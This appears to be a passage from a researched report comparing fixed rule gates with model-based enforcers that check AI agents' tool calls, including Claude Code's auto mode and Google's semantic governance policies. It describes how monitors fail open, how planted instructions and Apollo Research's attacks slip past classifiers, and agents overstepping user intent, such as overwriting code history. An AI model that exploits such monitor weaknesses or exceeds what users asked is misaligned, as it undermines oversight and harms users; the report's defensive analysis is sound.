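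A company can also have Claude Code run the company's own script as a gate before each tool call. By default, this gate usually fails open. According to Anthropic, if the script is missing, crashes or takes too long, Claude Code uses the user's ordinary permission settings to decide whether the call goes ahead. A script that exits with code 1, the usual error code, doesn't block the call either, because only code 2 means "block". A typo in the script's path can therefore disable the gate even if its rules are all correct. Claude Code displays an error notice when this happens, and a setting introduced in 2026 lets companies block the call instead.

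By contrast, every sample configuration in Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* that hands a decision to an outside service disables failing open and gives the service one second to answer. Failing closed on a timeout matters for security as well as reliability, because if a gate opens whenever its checker is slow, an attacker may be able to get an action through by giving the checker too much to read.

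All these responses require the gate to detect a failure. A rule file that allows too much can still be valid, in which case the gate will load and apply it without falling back to anything. The response can also differ between tools. During a fault, an airline's agent could keep looking up bookings under yesterday's rules while refunds wait for an engineer.

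## Enforcers that judge each case, and how they compare in tests

A company with fixed gates has to write their rules, check them and send them to every gate. People also have to update the adaptive enforcers that Google and Anthropic offer, though these seem to require much less work because their models can apply a policy written in plain language.

### Google's semantic governance policies

In November 2026, Google was offering a preview of its version, in which an administrator writes rules in ordinary English. One example rule from Google Cloud bans automated refunds of more than $75.

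Google's Agent Gateway intercepts each tool call that the agent's model proposes and sends it to a second model, along with the rules, the user's request and the conversation so far. The second model checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules. If the call fails either check, it doesn't run and the agent receives a denial message. For instance, a call to issue an $89 refund that a customer requested passes the first check but fails the second.

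Google doesn't translate the rules into a formal language such as Cedar. This brings little benefit for a $75 limit, which a Cedar rule could enforce exactly. The benefit is clearer in another of Google's examples, described in Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call*. A finance team's agent may send unreleased quarterly results only to addresses inside the company. The model allows an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. It also blocks the agent from following a hidden instruction in a document to delete drafts, because the user didn't ask for the deletion. A fixed gate could check the investor's address, but it would need a classifier to recognise that a message contains unreleased results.

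Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat warns that verdicts "may vary" because they come from a language model, and recommends reviewing them in a trial mode before enforcing them. Sehrawat also advises companies to include in the agent's instructions any facts a rule depends on, such as the date of the earnings release. If the company postpones the release and nobody updates the instructions, the model will judge by the wrong date. The hospital rule that kept an old drug code failed in a similar way.

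### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode combines fixed rules with a model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it handles each action:

1. A fixed list allows tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files. Users' own narrow allow-rules also apply here.
2. Another fixed rule allows edits to files inside the project folder, since the user can review those later.
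3. A classifier judges everything else, including shell commands and web requests.

The classifier is a language model with written instructions. It first makes a quick decision to allow or block an action, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it reconsiders the action, reasoning step by step. In a test on 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, this second step cut false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also let dangerous actions through more often.

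The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of tool calls. This prevents the agent from persuading it to approve an action, and keeps text that an attacker plants in a web page from reaching it. The airline gate ignores the agent's claims for the same reason. But the classifier also can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a search or made it up.

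Companies can edit the instructions on which systems to trust, what to block and which exceptions to allow. The standard version has more than twenty blocking rules, including one against disabling logs. So auto mode has written rules too, but a model decides whether an action breaks them.

Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

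In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the code's history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions to prevent this, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

### Judging a case and learning from it

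Auto mode may allow a command in one session and block it in another because the two users asked for different things. The classifier doesn't learn from these judgements, though. Its model and standard instructions stay the same until Anthropic releases a new version, so it is likely to repeat its mistakes until then.

A system learns in use if the cases it handles change how it handles later ones. Cloudflare's bot model, which is continuously retrained, and VEPA, which revises its rules from feedback, both learn in use. Neither Google nor Anthropic describes its enforcer as learning this way.

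People do the adapting instead. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* tells administrators to respond to a wrong verdict by reading the model's reason in the log, rewording the rule and trying it in trial mode. They can also turn off the check on the user's intent with a single setting. Small differences in wording matter, and Google Cloud advises against weak phrases such as "Try to avoid".

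Anthropic has also changed its classifier. A newer version checks whether code is being uploaded to a public or private destination, and whether a command would discard unsaved work. These changes go through much the same steps as updates to a gate.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's best-known evidence for auto mode compares it with people who approve each action. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the study replaced the command shown in one ordinary approval prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

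The testers rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked it in 937 (89%). The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
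| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so showing people everything the classifier had allowed would have added very little protection, at least with prompts like these.

Anthropic ran this experiment on its own product. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. The experiment also counted only dangerous commands, so an enforcer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

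The experiment tested approval prompts, not rule writing, which matters more for the comparison with fixed gates. The testers judged one command in the middle of other work, whereas someone writing a rule can spend an afternoon on it, run a solver and ask a colleague to check the result. The experiment is good evidence that a classifier beats tired people who click through prompts, but it doesn't show that a classifier beats a rule that a person wrote carefully.

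Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### An outside attempt to break auto mode

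Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing auto mode with artificial attacks. Anthropic revised the classifier in response, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

That figure covers both attacks Anthropic had seen and attacks Apollo had held back. On the held-back attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. So an update to an adaptive enforcer can break things that used to work, just as a new rule can. Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points, so the 7% is not an estimate for everyday use.

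In another outside test, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through planted text succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This result is less informative about the classifier because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no enforcer, so the agents were already resisting nearly every attack.

### A fixed gate and a model on the same tasks

Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS on an online shop as well as on the simulated airline:

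| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Shop, no gate | Shop, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| The same, if one "yes" from the customer can cover several changes | 36.8% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The results in the second row depend on how strictly one requirement is read. The policies tell the agent to get the customer's confirmation, which on a strict reading means a new confirmation for every change. The gate reduces violations under either reading, but by less under the lenient one. In the shop, 21 of the 40 violations that got past the gate were of two requirements it had no rule for.

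The gate doesn't seem to have made the agent less useful. The small drop in the shop could be due to chance. At the airline, the agent made a third as many changes with the gate as without it, but its chance of completing a task three times in a row rose from 23% to 37%. A forbidden change to a booking usually counts as a failed task in this benchmark, so blocking it gives the agent another try at the task.

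Yu and colleagues also built a model-based enforcer for the airline, following the published description of PolicyGuard. Its model reads the whole conversation before each change. With this enforcer the agent completed 47.2% of its tasks, almost the same share as with the gate. But the enforcer called its model 347 times in 250 conversations, and the average conversation took 37.1 seconds instead of 21.3. When a model on the researchers' own computers did the judging, the agent's chance of completing a task five times in a row was 16%, compared with 32% under the gate.

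These results cover task completion and speed, so they don't settle which enforcer lets more violations through. A side study gives some idea of how accurately a model judges such cases. Yu and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 a sample of 160 changes that a fixed checking program had already judged. When both looked at the same policy requirements, they disagreed on 77:

| Reason for the disagreement | Cases |
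|---|---|
| The model got a fact wrong that the records settle | 30 |
| The fixed program missed a violation | 3 |
| The policy allows more than one reading | 43 |
| Unresolved | 1 |

In four of the 30 cases, the model ruled that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation deadline. A fixed program doesn't make that kind of mistake unless its author wrote it in. The better models Anthropic has since released probably make fewer of these errors, but better arithmetic wouldn't resolve the 43 disagreements over what the policy means. Someone has to choose an interpretation, which a fixed program then applies to every customer.

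### The same facts under three kinds of enforcer

In most comparisons, the enforcers differ in the information they receive as well as in how they decide. Ravindran and Deochake avoided this in their tests of ToolGuardian by giving the same facts to three enforcers: a set of logic rules, an ordinary program that uses risk scores and hand-written checks, and a language model with written instructions.

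Each of the three correctly judged all 20 proposed actions and sequences of actions. Some of the sequences were dangerous only as a whole. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a customer database and to update a project page on the web, but doing the first and then the second could publish the customers' records.

On the question of which of 16 tools to admit, the results depended on the evidence:

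| Evidence about each tool | Logic rules | Scoring program | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 8 of 16 correct | 8 | 8 |
| Also its basic activity on the computer | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| Also its effects in a trial run | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Also its source code | 13 | 11 | 13 |

Source code made all three worse because it revealed powerful abilities in harmless tools. The scoring program then rejected five of the eight harmless ones.

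Ravindran and Deochake also removed parts of the policy. Without explicit rules about permitted actions and dangerous combinations, the model's score on the 20 cases fell to 15. The scoring program's score fell to 16 without its rules on combinations, and to 12 in a still simpler version. In these tests, the written rules mattered more than whether a model or a program applied them.

Ravindran and Deochake designed the 20 cases along with the rules, so the perfect scores show only that three different enforcers can carry out the same policy, not that the policy would work in unforeseen cases. Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge that logic rules shift the effort into specifying the policy. The model scored lower without detailed instructions, which suggests that an adaptive enforcer needs much of the same effort.

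### The same action with and without permission

A good enforcer has to allow an action when the agent has permission and block the same action when it doesn't. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark of 50 scenarios, each describing one action, such as a refund, in four situations. In two the agent has permission, and in the other two it doesn't, perhaps because a manager has withdrawn it. An enforcer that always gives the same answer therefore gets half the situations wrong.

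Jing and colleagues tested eight enforcers on 160 of these situations. The general model Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's Safeguard, which is made for applying written policies, judged all of them correctly. A model trained to detect harmful content allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. A refund request, for example, contains nothing offensive even when the agent lacks permission to grant it.

The models did less well on 1,215 requests that came with formal rules, some of them written in Cedar. Qwen3.5-27B judged 99.1% of these correctly, but Safeguard judged only 84.2% correctly, mainly because it refused 174 of the 767 permitted requests. A smaller Qwen model approved 261 of the 448 forbidden ones. Policy engines supplied the correct answers, so no model could have scored higher than they did. A company that already has formal rules and reliable facts has little reason to use a model to apply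 the rules.

Jing and colleagues also found that an enforcer can block a high share of actions because it is malfunctioning. When they asked the smaller Qwen model to lay out its reasoning in a set structure, it often gave answers that the software couldn't read, so the software blocked those actions. In one run, the enforcer blocked all 80 forbidden actions, but it also blocked 70 of the 80 permitted ones. The model had refused 22 of the forbidden actions, and the software blocked the other 58 because it couldn't read the model's answers.

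Forcing the model to use a valid format fixed this, and 71 of the 80 permitted actions then went through. But the fix also changed some of the model's judgements, although nobody had changed the policy or meant to change who could do what. Compared with a simpler version that asked only for a decision, the repaired one allowed 13 more permitted actions and blocked two that had worked before, a refund and a handover between medical staff.

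Adding a second enforcer had a similar effect. When Safeguard reviewed everything that Qwen3.5-27B had approved, it blocked the one request that model had wrongly approved, but also 171 permitted requests. Jing and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a list of permitted requests before making any change and rejecting the change if any of them stops working, even if the total improves.

### What the tests leave out

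Each of these tests keeps the policy, the tools and the kinds of request the same throughout. Apollo and Jing and colleagues did measure changes to an enforcer, but under those fixed conditions. The tests compare enforcers at a single moment, while the case for or against a fixed gate depends largely on what happens afterwards. None of them measures how long a failure goes unnoticed, how long a repair takes or how many repairs cause new failures.

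For NOMOS, Yu and colleagues wrote a policy for a simulated bank that required the customer to confirm each change in a separate message. The benchmark's customers give only one instruction, so the rule blocked legitimate work. Yu and colleagues rewrote two clauses and compiled the rules again. They disclose this, but all their reported banking results come from the revised policy. A real bank's customers would have been subject to the first version until somebody fixed it, and a test that starts after the fix leaves that period out.

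This omission hides weaknesses and strengths on both sides. A fixed gate performs best just after people have written its rules for the current situation. But a frozen test also doesn't measure the benefit of checks that people can run on a new rule before it takes effect.

### A test that includes updates

A better test could have two teams look after the simulated airline's agent for twelve weeks, one with a fixed gate and the other with an adaptive enforcer. Both teams would have the same agent, the same hours of staff time and the same models to help them. The organisers would change the situation on a schedule that the teams didn't know:

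- In week 2 the airline issues a new policy document.
- In week 4 the booking system starts using a different code for basic economy, and nobody announces it.
- In week 7 customers begin to make a kind of request that the policy covers but that neither team has seen.
- In week 10 attackers switch to a new method.

The teams would learn about failures only the way a company does, from complaints, logs and any audits they chose to run. The organisers would know the right answer to every request, so they could also count the false allows that nobody reported.

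The main result would be the average error rate over the whole period:

average error = *e* + (*d*₁*t*₁ + *d*₂*t*₂ + …) / *T*

Here *e* is the error rate in a frozen test, *d* is the extra error that each change causes, *t* is the number of days until the team repairs it, and *T* is the length of the test in days.

Suppose the gate makes errors in 2% of cases and the adaptive enforcer in 4% (all figures in this example are invented). A new policy then adds 10 percentage points to both error rates. If the gate's team takes 21 days to fix this and the adaptive enforcer's team takes two, the error rates over 84 days average 4.5% for the gate and 4.2% for the adaptive enforcer. The gate would do better in the frozen test but slightly worse in this one. If its team took only seven days, the gate would average 2.8% and do better in both.

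The organisers should report false blocks and false allows separately, because a single average could hide a dangerous tradeoff between them. They should also rerun a fixed list of permitted and forbidden requests after every update, as Jing and colleagues suggest, to catch fixes that break something else.

One skilled editor could decide the outcome, so each arrangement would need several teams, which would make the test expensive. Replacing the staff with language models would be much cheaper, and the models could run through the twelve weeks in a few hours. But the test would then only measure how well models update an enforcer, and many companies still leave the final decision to a person.

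## How fast rules are changed, and when speed helps

The time a team needs to repair its rules can decide whether a fixed gate makes fewer errors than an adaptive enforcer. A repair has four parts, and a company can measure each one from its incident log, its version history and the gate's own logs:

| Part | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The rule makes its first wrong decision | Somebody reports the fault |
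| Drafting | Somebody reports the fault | An author saves a new rule |
| Checking | An author saves a new rule | A reviewer approves the final version |
| Deploying | A reviewer approves the final version | The last gate loads it |

A company usually learns when a fault began only after repairing it, by applying the corrected rule to old decisions and finding the first one that comes out differently. The company's average time to notice a fault will also look shorter than it is, because the incident log leaves out faults that nobody has noticed yet.

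### Measures from software teams

Software teams already measure how quickly and how safely they change their programs. Harvey (2026), in *A history of DORA’s software delivery metrics*, traces the best-known measures to DORA, a research programme that has studied such teams since 2014. DORA defines four that suit a rule file:

- **Lead time** runs from the moment a developer saves a change in the version history until the change is live.
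- **Deployment frequency** is the number of releases in a given period.
- **Change fail rate** is the share of releases that need immediate intervention, such as undoing them.
- **Recovery time** is how long the team takes to recover from a failed release.

Lead time covers only checking and deploying a change. The hospital that repaired its amiodarone alert in one day would have scored well on it, although nobody had noticed the fault for more than three years. Since 2023, DORA's recovery time has excluded failures that no release caused, so it would not count a rule that stopped working because somebody changed a drug's code.

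In 2015 DORA found that the best teams were both faster and more stable than others. Good tests may be what allows those teams to move quickly, so the finding doesn't show that a team can drop its tests without harm. Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of one program in a single week in 2026, but each went out in waves, starting with non-paying customers.

### When skipping a review pays

Suppose a gap in the rules lets through *h* harmful actions a day and stays open for *t* days. The update that closes it has a probability *p* of being faulty, and a faulty update does damage *D*. The expected loss is

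loss = *h* × *t* + *p* × *D*

For simplicity, *D* counts harmful actions let through and legitimate actions refused as equally bad.

In an invented example, a company considers dropping a two-day review. This would raise the chance of a faulty update from 1% to 5%, and a faulty update costs 2,000 events. The extra risk is therefore 0.04 × 2,000 = 80 events. Dropping the review saves two days of harmful actions, so it pays only if the gap admits more than 40 a day:

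| Harmful actions a day | Expected loss with review | Expected loss without review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 100 |
| 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 220 | 100 |

The damage from a faulty update depends on how long the update stays in place. One that wrongly blocks 1,000 payments a day might last two days before complaints get it reversed, while one that wrongly allows 10 a day might last 200 days. Each would cause 2,000 errors. A staged rollout might reduce the first total to 200, and skipping the review would then be worthwhile for any gap that admits more than four harmful actions a day. A staged rollout would help much less with the second update, because nobody would notice the errors in the first stage. Speed is therefore safer for updates that can only tighten the rules than for updates that might loosen them.

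A company can sometimes avoid the choice by switching off the affected tool during the review. If the tool carries out 30 legitimate tasks a day and the gap lets through 100 harmful actions a day, switching the tool off for two days would stop 60 legitimate tasks and 200 harmful actions.

Shortening review often saves little time. If a gap went unnoticed for 200 days, a two-day review adds only 1% to that time. Better monitoring could save far more time.

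### The revision of an aircraft warning system

TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system required on large airliners, took much longer to fix. It tracks nearby aircraft and instructs the pilot to climb or descend, typically 25 to 30 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. If both aircraft have the system, the units coordinate their instructions so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. TCAS applies fixed rules that only people can change, but it isn't a gate, because pilots can ignore it.

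The designers of TCAS originally assumed that pilots would follow its instructions. In Europe, about 20% of pilots did not respond, according to Chabert and Drévillon (2008), in *Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1*. Version 7 therefore let two TCAS units reverse their instructions if the situation got worse. But it would not reverse them while two aircraft converging in altitude remained within 100 feet of each other, according to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012).

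*Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 Using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator* (Chludzinski, 2009) recounts how people found the problem and tested the repair. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory raised concerns about the reversal rules in December 1999, too late to change version 7. A European monitoring project described the fault in April 2000. The American committee responsible for the standard closed in the summer of 2001, which left no clear procedure for changing it (in Hart's terms, a rule of change).

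On 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 were on converging courses at about 36,000 feet over Überlingen, in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. As they began descending, their TCAS instructed them to climb, but they followed the controller. The Boeing's crew followed their own TCAS's instruction to descend. The units then called for a steeper climb from the Tupolev and a steeper descent from the Boeing. Because the aircraft stayed at nearly the same height as they descended, the units never reversed their instructions, and the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. Chabert and Drévillon think a reversal might have prevented the collision.

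The committee reconvened in 2004. The repair took more than 15 years from the first European description of the fault:

| Part | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | January to April 2000, from the start of European monitoring | About 3 months |
| Drafting | April 2000 to July 2004 | 4 years 3 months |
| Checking | July 2004 to February 2007 | 2 years 7 months |
| Deploying | February 2007 to December 2015 | 8 years 10 months |

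These divisions are approximate, since some tests began during drafting and others continued after the final draft.

The checks were worthwhile. Early simulations showed that one part of the repair made matters worse when both pilots obeyed their instructions, so the designers removed it. They also abandoned a later adjustment that helped in some encounters but caused problems in many more.

The full evaluation used about 8.4 million simulated encounters, with manoeuvres timed to strain the system most. When one pilot ignored TCAS, the new version prevented 648 near-collisions that had occurred under version 7 and caused 40 new ones. When both pilots obeyed, it prevented none and caused 23, mostly in encounters with very fast climbs or descents and an uncommon combination of equipment. Chludzinski judged this small loss acceptable.

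Deployment took longer than drafting and checking combined. Chabert and Drévillon had considered January 2011 a late start for introducing the new version and December 2013 a late finish. According to EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, the actual deadlines were March 2012 for new aircraft and December 2015 for existing ones. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) justifies the long transition by citing the time the industry needed to adapt and the availability of equipment.

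Chabert and Drévillon estimated that Europe would have one collision every three years under version 7 and one every 12 years under the new version. Each year without the upgrade therefore added about a quarter of a collision. If every aircraft had kept version 7 until the final deadline, the time spent deploying the upgrade would have added about two collisions, and the time spent checking it about 0.6. The actual figure for deployment was lower because some aircraft had the new version earlier. The estimate is also rough because the assumed frequency of the reversal fault came from two events at one airline.

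Unlike the aircraft, a gate that receives its rules over a network doesn't need new equipment when those rules change. Its owner can keep the tests that caught the faulty repair and still deploy changes in far less than nine years.

### Flaws found faster than people can fix them

Language models can also help people notice problems faster, as they have with security flaws in software. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which uses its models to look for flaws in widely used software. Much of that software is open source, and its maintainers, often volunteers, have to check the reports and write the fixes.

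*What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (Help Net Security, 2026) covers a study by the security company Tuskira. In the first nine weeks or so, Anthropic reported about 25 verified flaws a day to open-source projects, which visibly fixed about 1.5 a day. By the end of that period, about 6% of the 1,596 reported flaws had been patched. Maintainers typically acknowledged a report within five hours, so the delay came after acknowledgment.

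By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. The share with a known patch had doubled, but the number without one had tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,500. The actual number of unpatched flaws is somewhat smaller because some maintainers publish patches without announcing them.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a more alarming comparison. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings to its total but marked only 15 more as fixed in its public ledger. That count is probably much too low, because Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) quoted a figure of 421 patches from Anthropic's separate dashboard, and that figure had risen by 208 by November.

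Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that both counts also omit flaws companies fix in their own products. Mozilla used Anthropic's models to find and fix 271 bugs for a single Firefox release, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). A well-staffed team that controls the whole process can evidently fix AI-found flaws in bulk.

Elsewhere, much of the delay comes from checking reports. In October Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*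 reports that only about one vulnerability report in ten over the past year led to a published flaw. Showing that a reported flaw is harmless can take longer than confirming that it is dangerous.

A serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow its disclosures, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. Companies that use the software then commonly test a patch for two to six weeks, because stricter input checks, for example, might reject data that used to work. Tuskira estimates that three to five months pass between the private report of a flaw and the installation of a patch.

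For most flaws, that delay may do little harm. In the loss model, a flaw that nobody exploits has an *h* of zero, so a careful review adds no harmful actions. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it could attribute to Anthropic's models. In June, Help Net Security reported that the number of flaws needing fast action had stayed flat. It forecast about 66,000 published flaws in 2026, but *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the total passed 100,000 on 13 November. Even if the share of flaws that are urgent is the same, the higher total means people now have more urgent work.

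Tuskira suggests sorting flaws by whether the affected code is in use, who can reach it, whether attacks are under way and whether another control already stops them. The answers determine whether a company repairs the flaw immediately, repairs it in stages or records a decision to wait. A company that has a model search its gate for false allows could sort the findings the same way. Otherwise its reviewers might spend time on gaps that nobody is exploiting.

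Hurried repairs also cause trouble, although the evidence from November 2026 is mixed. Head Topics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott* reports that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed an outage at the National Security Agency on urgent patches for PHP, a programming language used on many websites. Some commentators linked other outages that week to the rush to patch. But PYMNTS's *Chase, Microsoft and FAA Meltdowns Hand AI Its Big Moment* calls the failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) unrelated. The FAA failure, for instance, followed a router replacement.

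### Whether people are slower

The available figures cover different parts of the process, so they give only a rough scale:

| Process | What the figure covers | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's firewall rules, 2019 | Deploying 99% of changes | 2.29 seconds | Graham-Cumming |
| Cloudflare's bot feature file, 2025 | Interval between automatic versions | 5 minutes | Cloudflare |
| CrowdStrike's detection rules, March 2024 | Stress test of a new rule type to release of its first rule | Same day | CrowdStrike |
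| Serious flaws in open-source software | Average time to a patch | 2 weeks | Techzine |
| Flaws found by Anthropic's model | Private report to installed repair | 3–5 months (estimate) | Help Net Security |
| Cloudflare's bot-score model, 2019–2025 | Average interval between versions | About 9 months | Cloudflare |
| Hospital alert for amiodarone | Noticing, then repair | Over 3 years, then 1 day | Wright and colleagues |
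| TCAS reversal rules | Description of the fault to final deadline | Over 15 years | Chludzinski, EASA |

People are slow when they have to establish what the right behaviour is, as with TCAS and the reports to OpenSSL, but they can change written rules quickly. In 2019 Cloudflare's firewall team handled a request for a rule change about every three hours, while the company's learned bot model got a new version about every nine months. The model had no clear chance of adapting faster than the rule writers until Cloudflare began continuous retraining in August 2026.

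With Google's and Anthropic's enforcers, people still have to reword the instructions or, if the problem is in the model itself, wait for a new version. Little data has been published on how long these corrections take. Someone also has to notice the wrong decisions, which may take just as long as with a fixed gate.

The best argument that an adaptive enforcer is faster is that it may not need a repair. If customers start making a new kind of request, its model may judge the first one correctly, whereas a gate may refuse such requests until somebody writes a rule. This helps most when requests change often and a wrong judgement does little damage.

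Changing rules slowly protects people only if somebody uses the time to look for the right faults. The time was used this way in the TCAS simulations, but it protected nobody in the three years before the hospital noticed its broken alert. A delay can also create false confidence. CrowdStrike released its faulty rule more than four months after the stress test, and trusted it partly because earlier rules of the same type had worked.

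## Whether people can read the rules and predict their effects

Reviewers who misunderstand what the rules do can approve a bad change even after weeks of review. Calling rules "legible" may mean that a person can read a single rule, predict what the whole set will do with a request, or reconstruct why the gate made a past decision. The same rules can make one of these tasks easy and another hard.

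### Three clear rules with a surprising result

Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability*, asked students to manage the files of an imaginary music department. In one task, a teaching assistant called Jana couldn't edit a handout. Many students tried to fix this by adding a rule for her, which left three relevant rules:

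- Members of one group may read and edit the handout.
- Members of another group may not.
- Jana may read and edit the handout.

Each rule is easy to understand, but Jana still couldn't edit the handout despite the last rule. She belonged to both groups, and when rules for the same file conflict, Windows gives the ban priority. To predict this, a reader has to know who is in each group and which rule takes precedence, and neither is in the rules. Amazon's gate also gives bans priority, so a new permission for Jana wouldn't help there either.

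The 54 students worked in three groups of 18. The first used the standard Windows screens, and the second used a grid that showed each person's actual access. The third used the same grid, but a rule about a person overrode a rule about that person's user group.

| | Windows screens | Grid | Grid, personal rules override group rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved Jana's problem | 44% | 11% | 89% |
| Correct over six tasks | 33% | 42% | 70% |

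Showing students the actual permissions helped a little overall, but changing how the rules combined helped much more. With that change, though, only 50% succeeded in a task where a group's ban was supposed to override a member's own permissions, compared with 88% of those who used the grid with Windows' usual precedence. Failing could leave a file open to someone who should have lost access. The students were editing rules, so these results measure prediction only indirectly.

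### How well people predict decisions

*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) tested prediction more directly. It gave 41 graduate students and software engineers policies that control access to files in Amazon's cloud. One policy contained several narrow permissions and a broad one that opened every storage area. In another task, participants compared two policies that looked different but allowed exactly the same access. They answered from the policy text, then answered again with a summary of what the policies allowed:

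| Task | Correct from the policy text | Correct with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy allows | 25 of 41 (61%) | 41 (100%) |
| Name an allowed file outside the expected area | 29 (71%) | 35 (85%) |
| Recognise that the other version adds no access | 18 (44%) | 39 (95%) |
| Recognise that the other version removes no access | 16 (39%) | 38 (93%) |

More than half the participants saw changes that didn't exist. The summaries helped a lot, although some of the improvement may have come from seeing each policy twice.

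To make a summary, a program calculates exactly what a policy allows, a language model shortens the result, and the program measures how closely the short version matches. The measurement is necessary because, of 546 Amazon policies, the model's version matched exactly for 497 but had almost nothing in common with the correct answer for 27.

Reading the text also takes expertise. Andalibi, Dev and colleagues (2021), in *Making Access Control Easy in IoT*, asked 52 people 23 questions about which connections access lists allowed for internet-connected devices. The participants were mostly students, and all had passed a test of basic networking knowledge that 24 of the 76 applicants failed. Those who read the lists as plain text did significantly better if they knew more about security. This knowledge made no significant difference for those who used a diagram, who were more accurate than the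 text readers at every level of knowledge.

People can mispredict what a rule will do even when they have just chosen it. In *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You* (Tonni, 2026), an assistant remembers that somebody bought a desk for a temporary workspace. Twenty people chose whether the assistant could use this memory for no recommendations, the original task only, or any task. After seeing one permitted and one blocked use, they predicted whether their rule would let the assistant use the memory to recommend a lamp for the workspace and a bookcase for a new apartment. Ten were wrong or unsure about at least one. The participants were classmates and friends of the researchers and typically spent 41 seconds on the survey, so this is weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen.

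The examples they saw were also poorly chosen. Every available rule would have blocked the blocked example, so it didn't help people tell the rules apart. For one of the available rules, 36 of the 39 possible pairs of examples had this flaw, but three well-chosen examples would have been enough to identify it.

### Seeing a rule and missing its mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people across four experiments to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a simple formula that used either two or eight features of the apartment and, for example, added $350,000 for each bathroom. Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only the price it produced.

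In the first two experiments, which measured how well people predicted the model's price, those who saw the two-feature formula did best. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even compared with those who saw no formula. Showing people a short rule seems to help them predict its results, but showing them a long one may not.

Seeing the formula didn't help people catch its mistakes. The model greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, and in three of the four experiments, participants who could see the formula corrected the error less than those who couldn't. In the other experiment, participants made their own estimates before learning about the model. In the final experiment, a warning that the apartment was unusual removed the difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula's details distracted people from the apartment itself.

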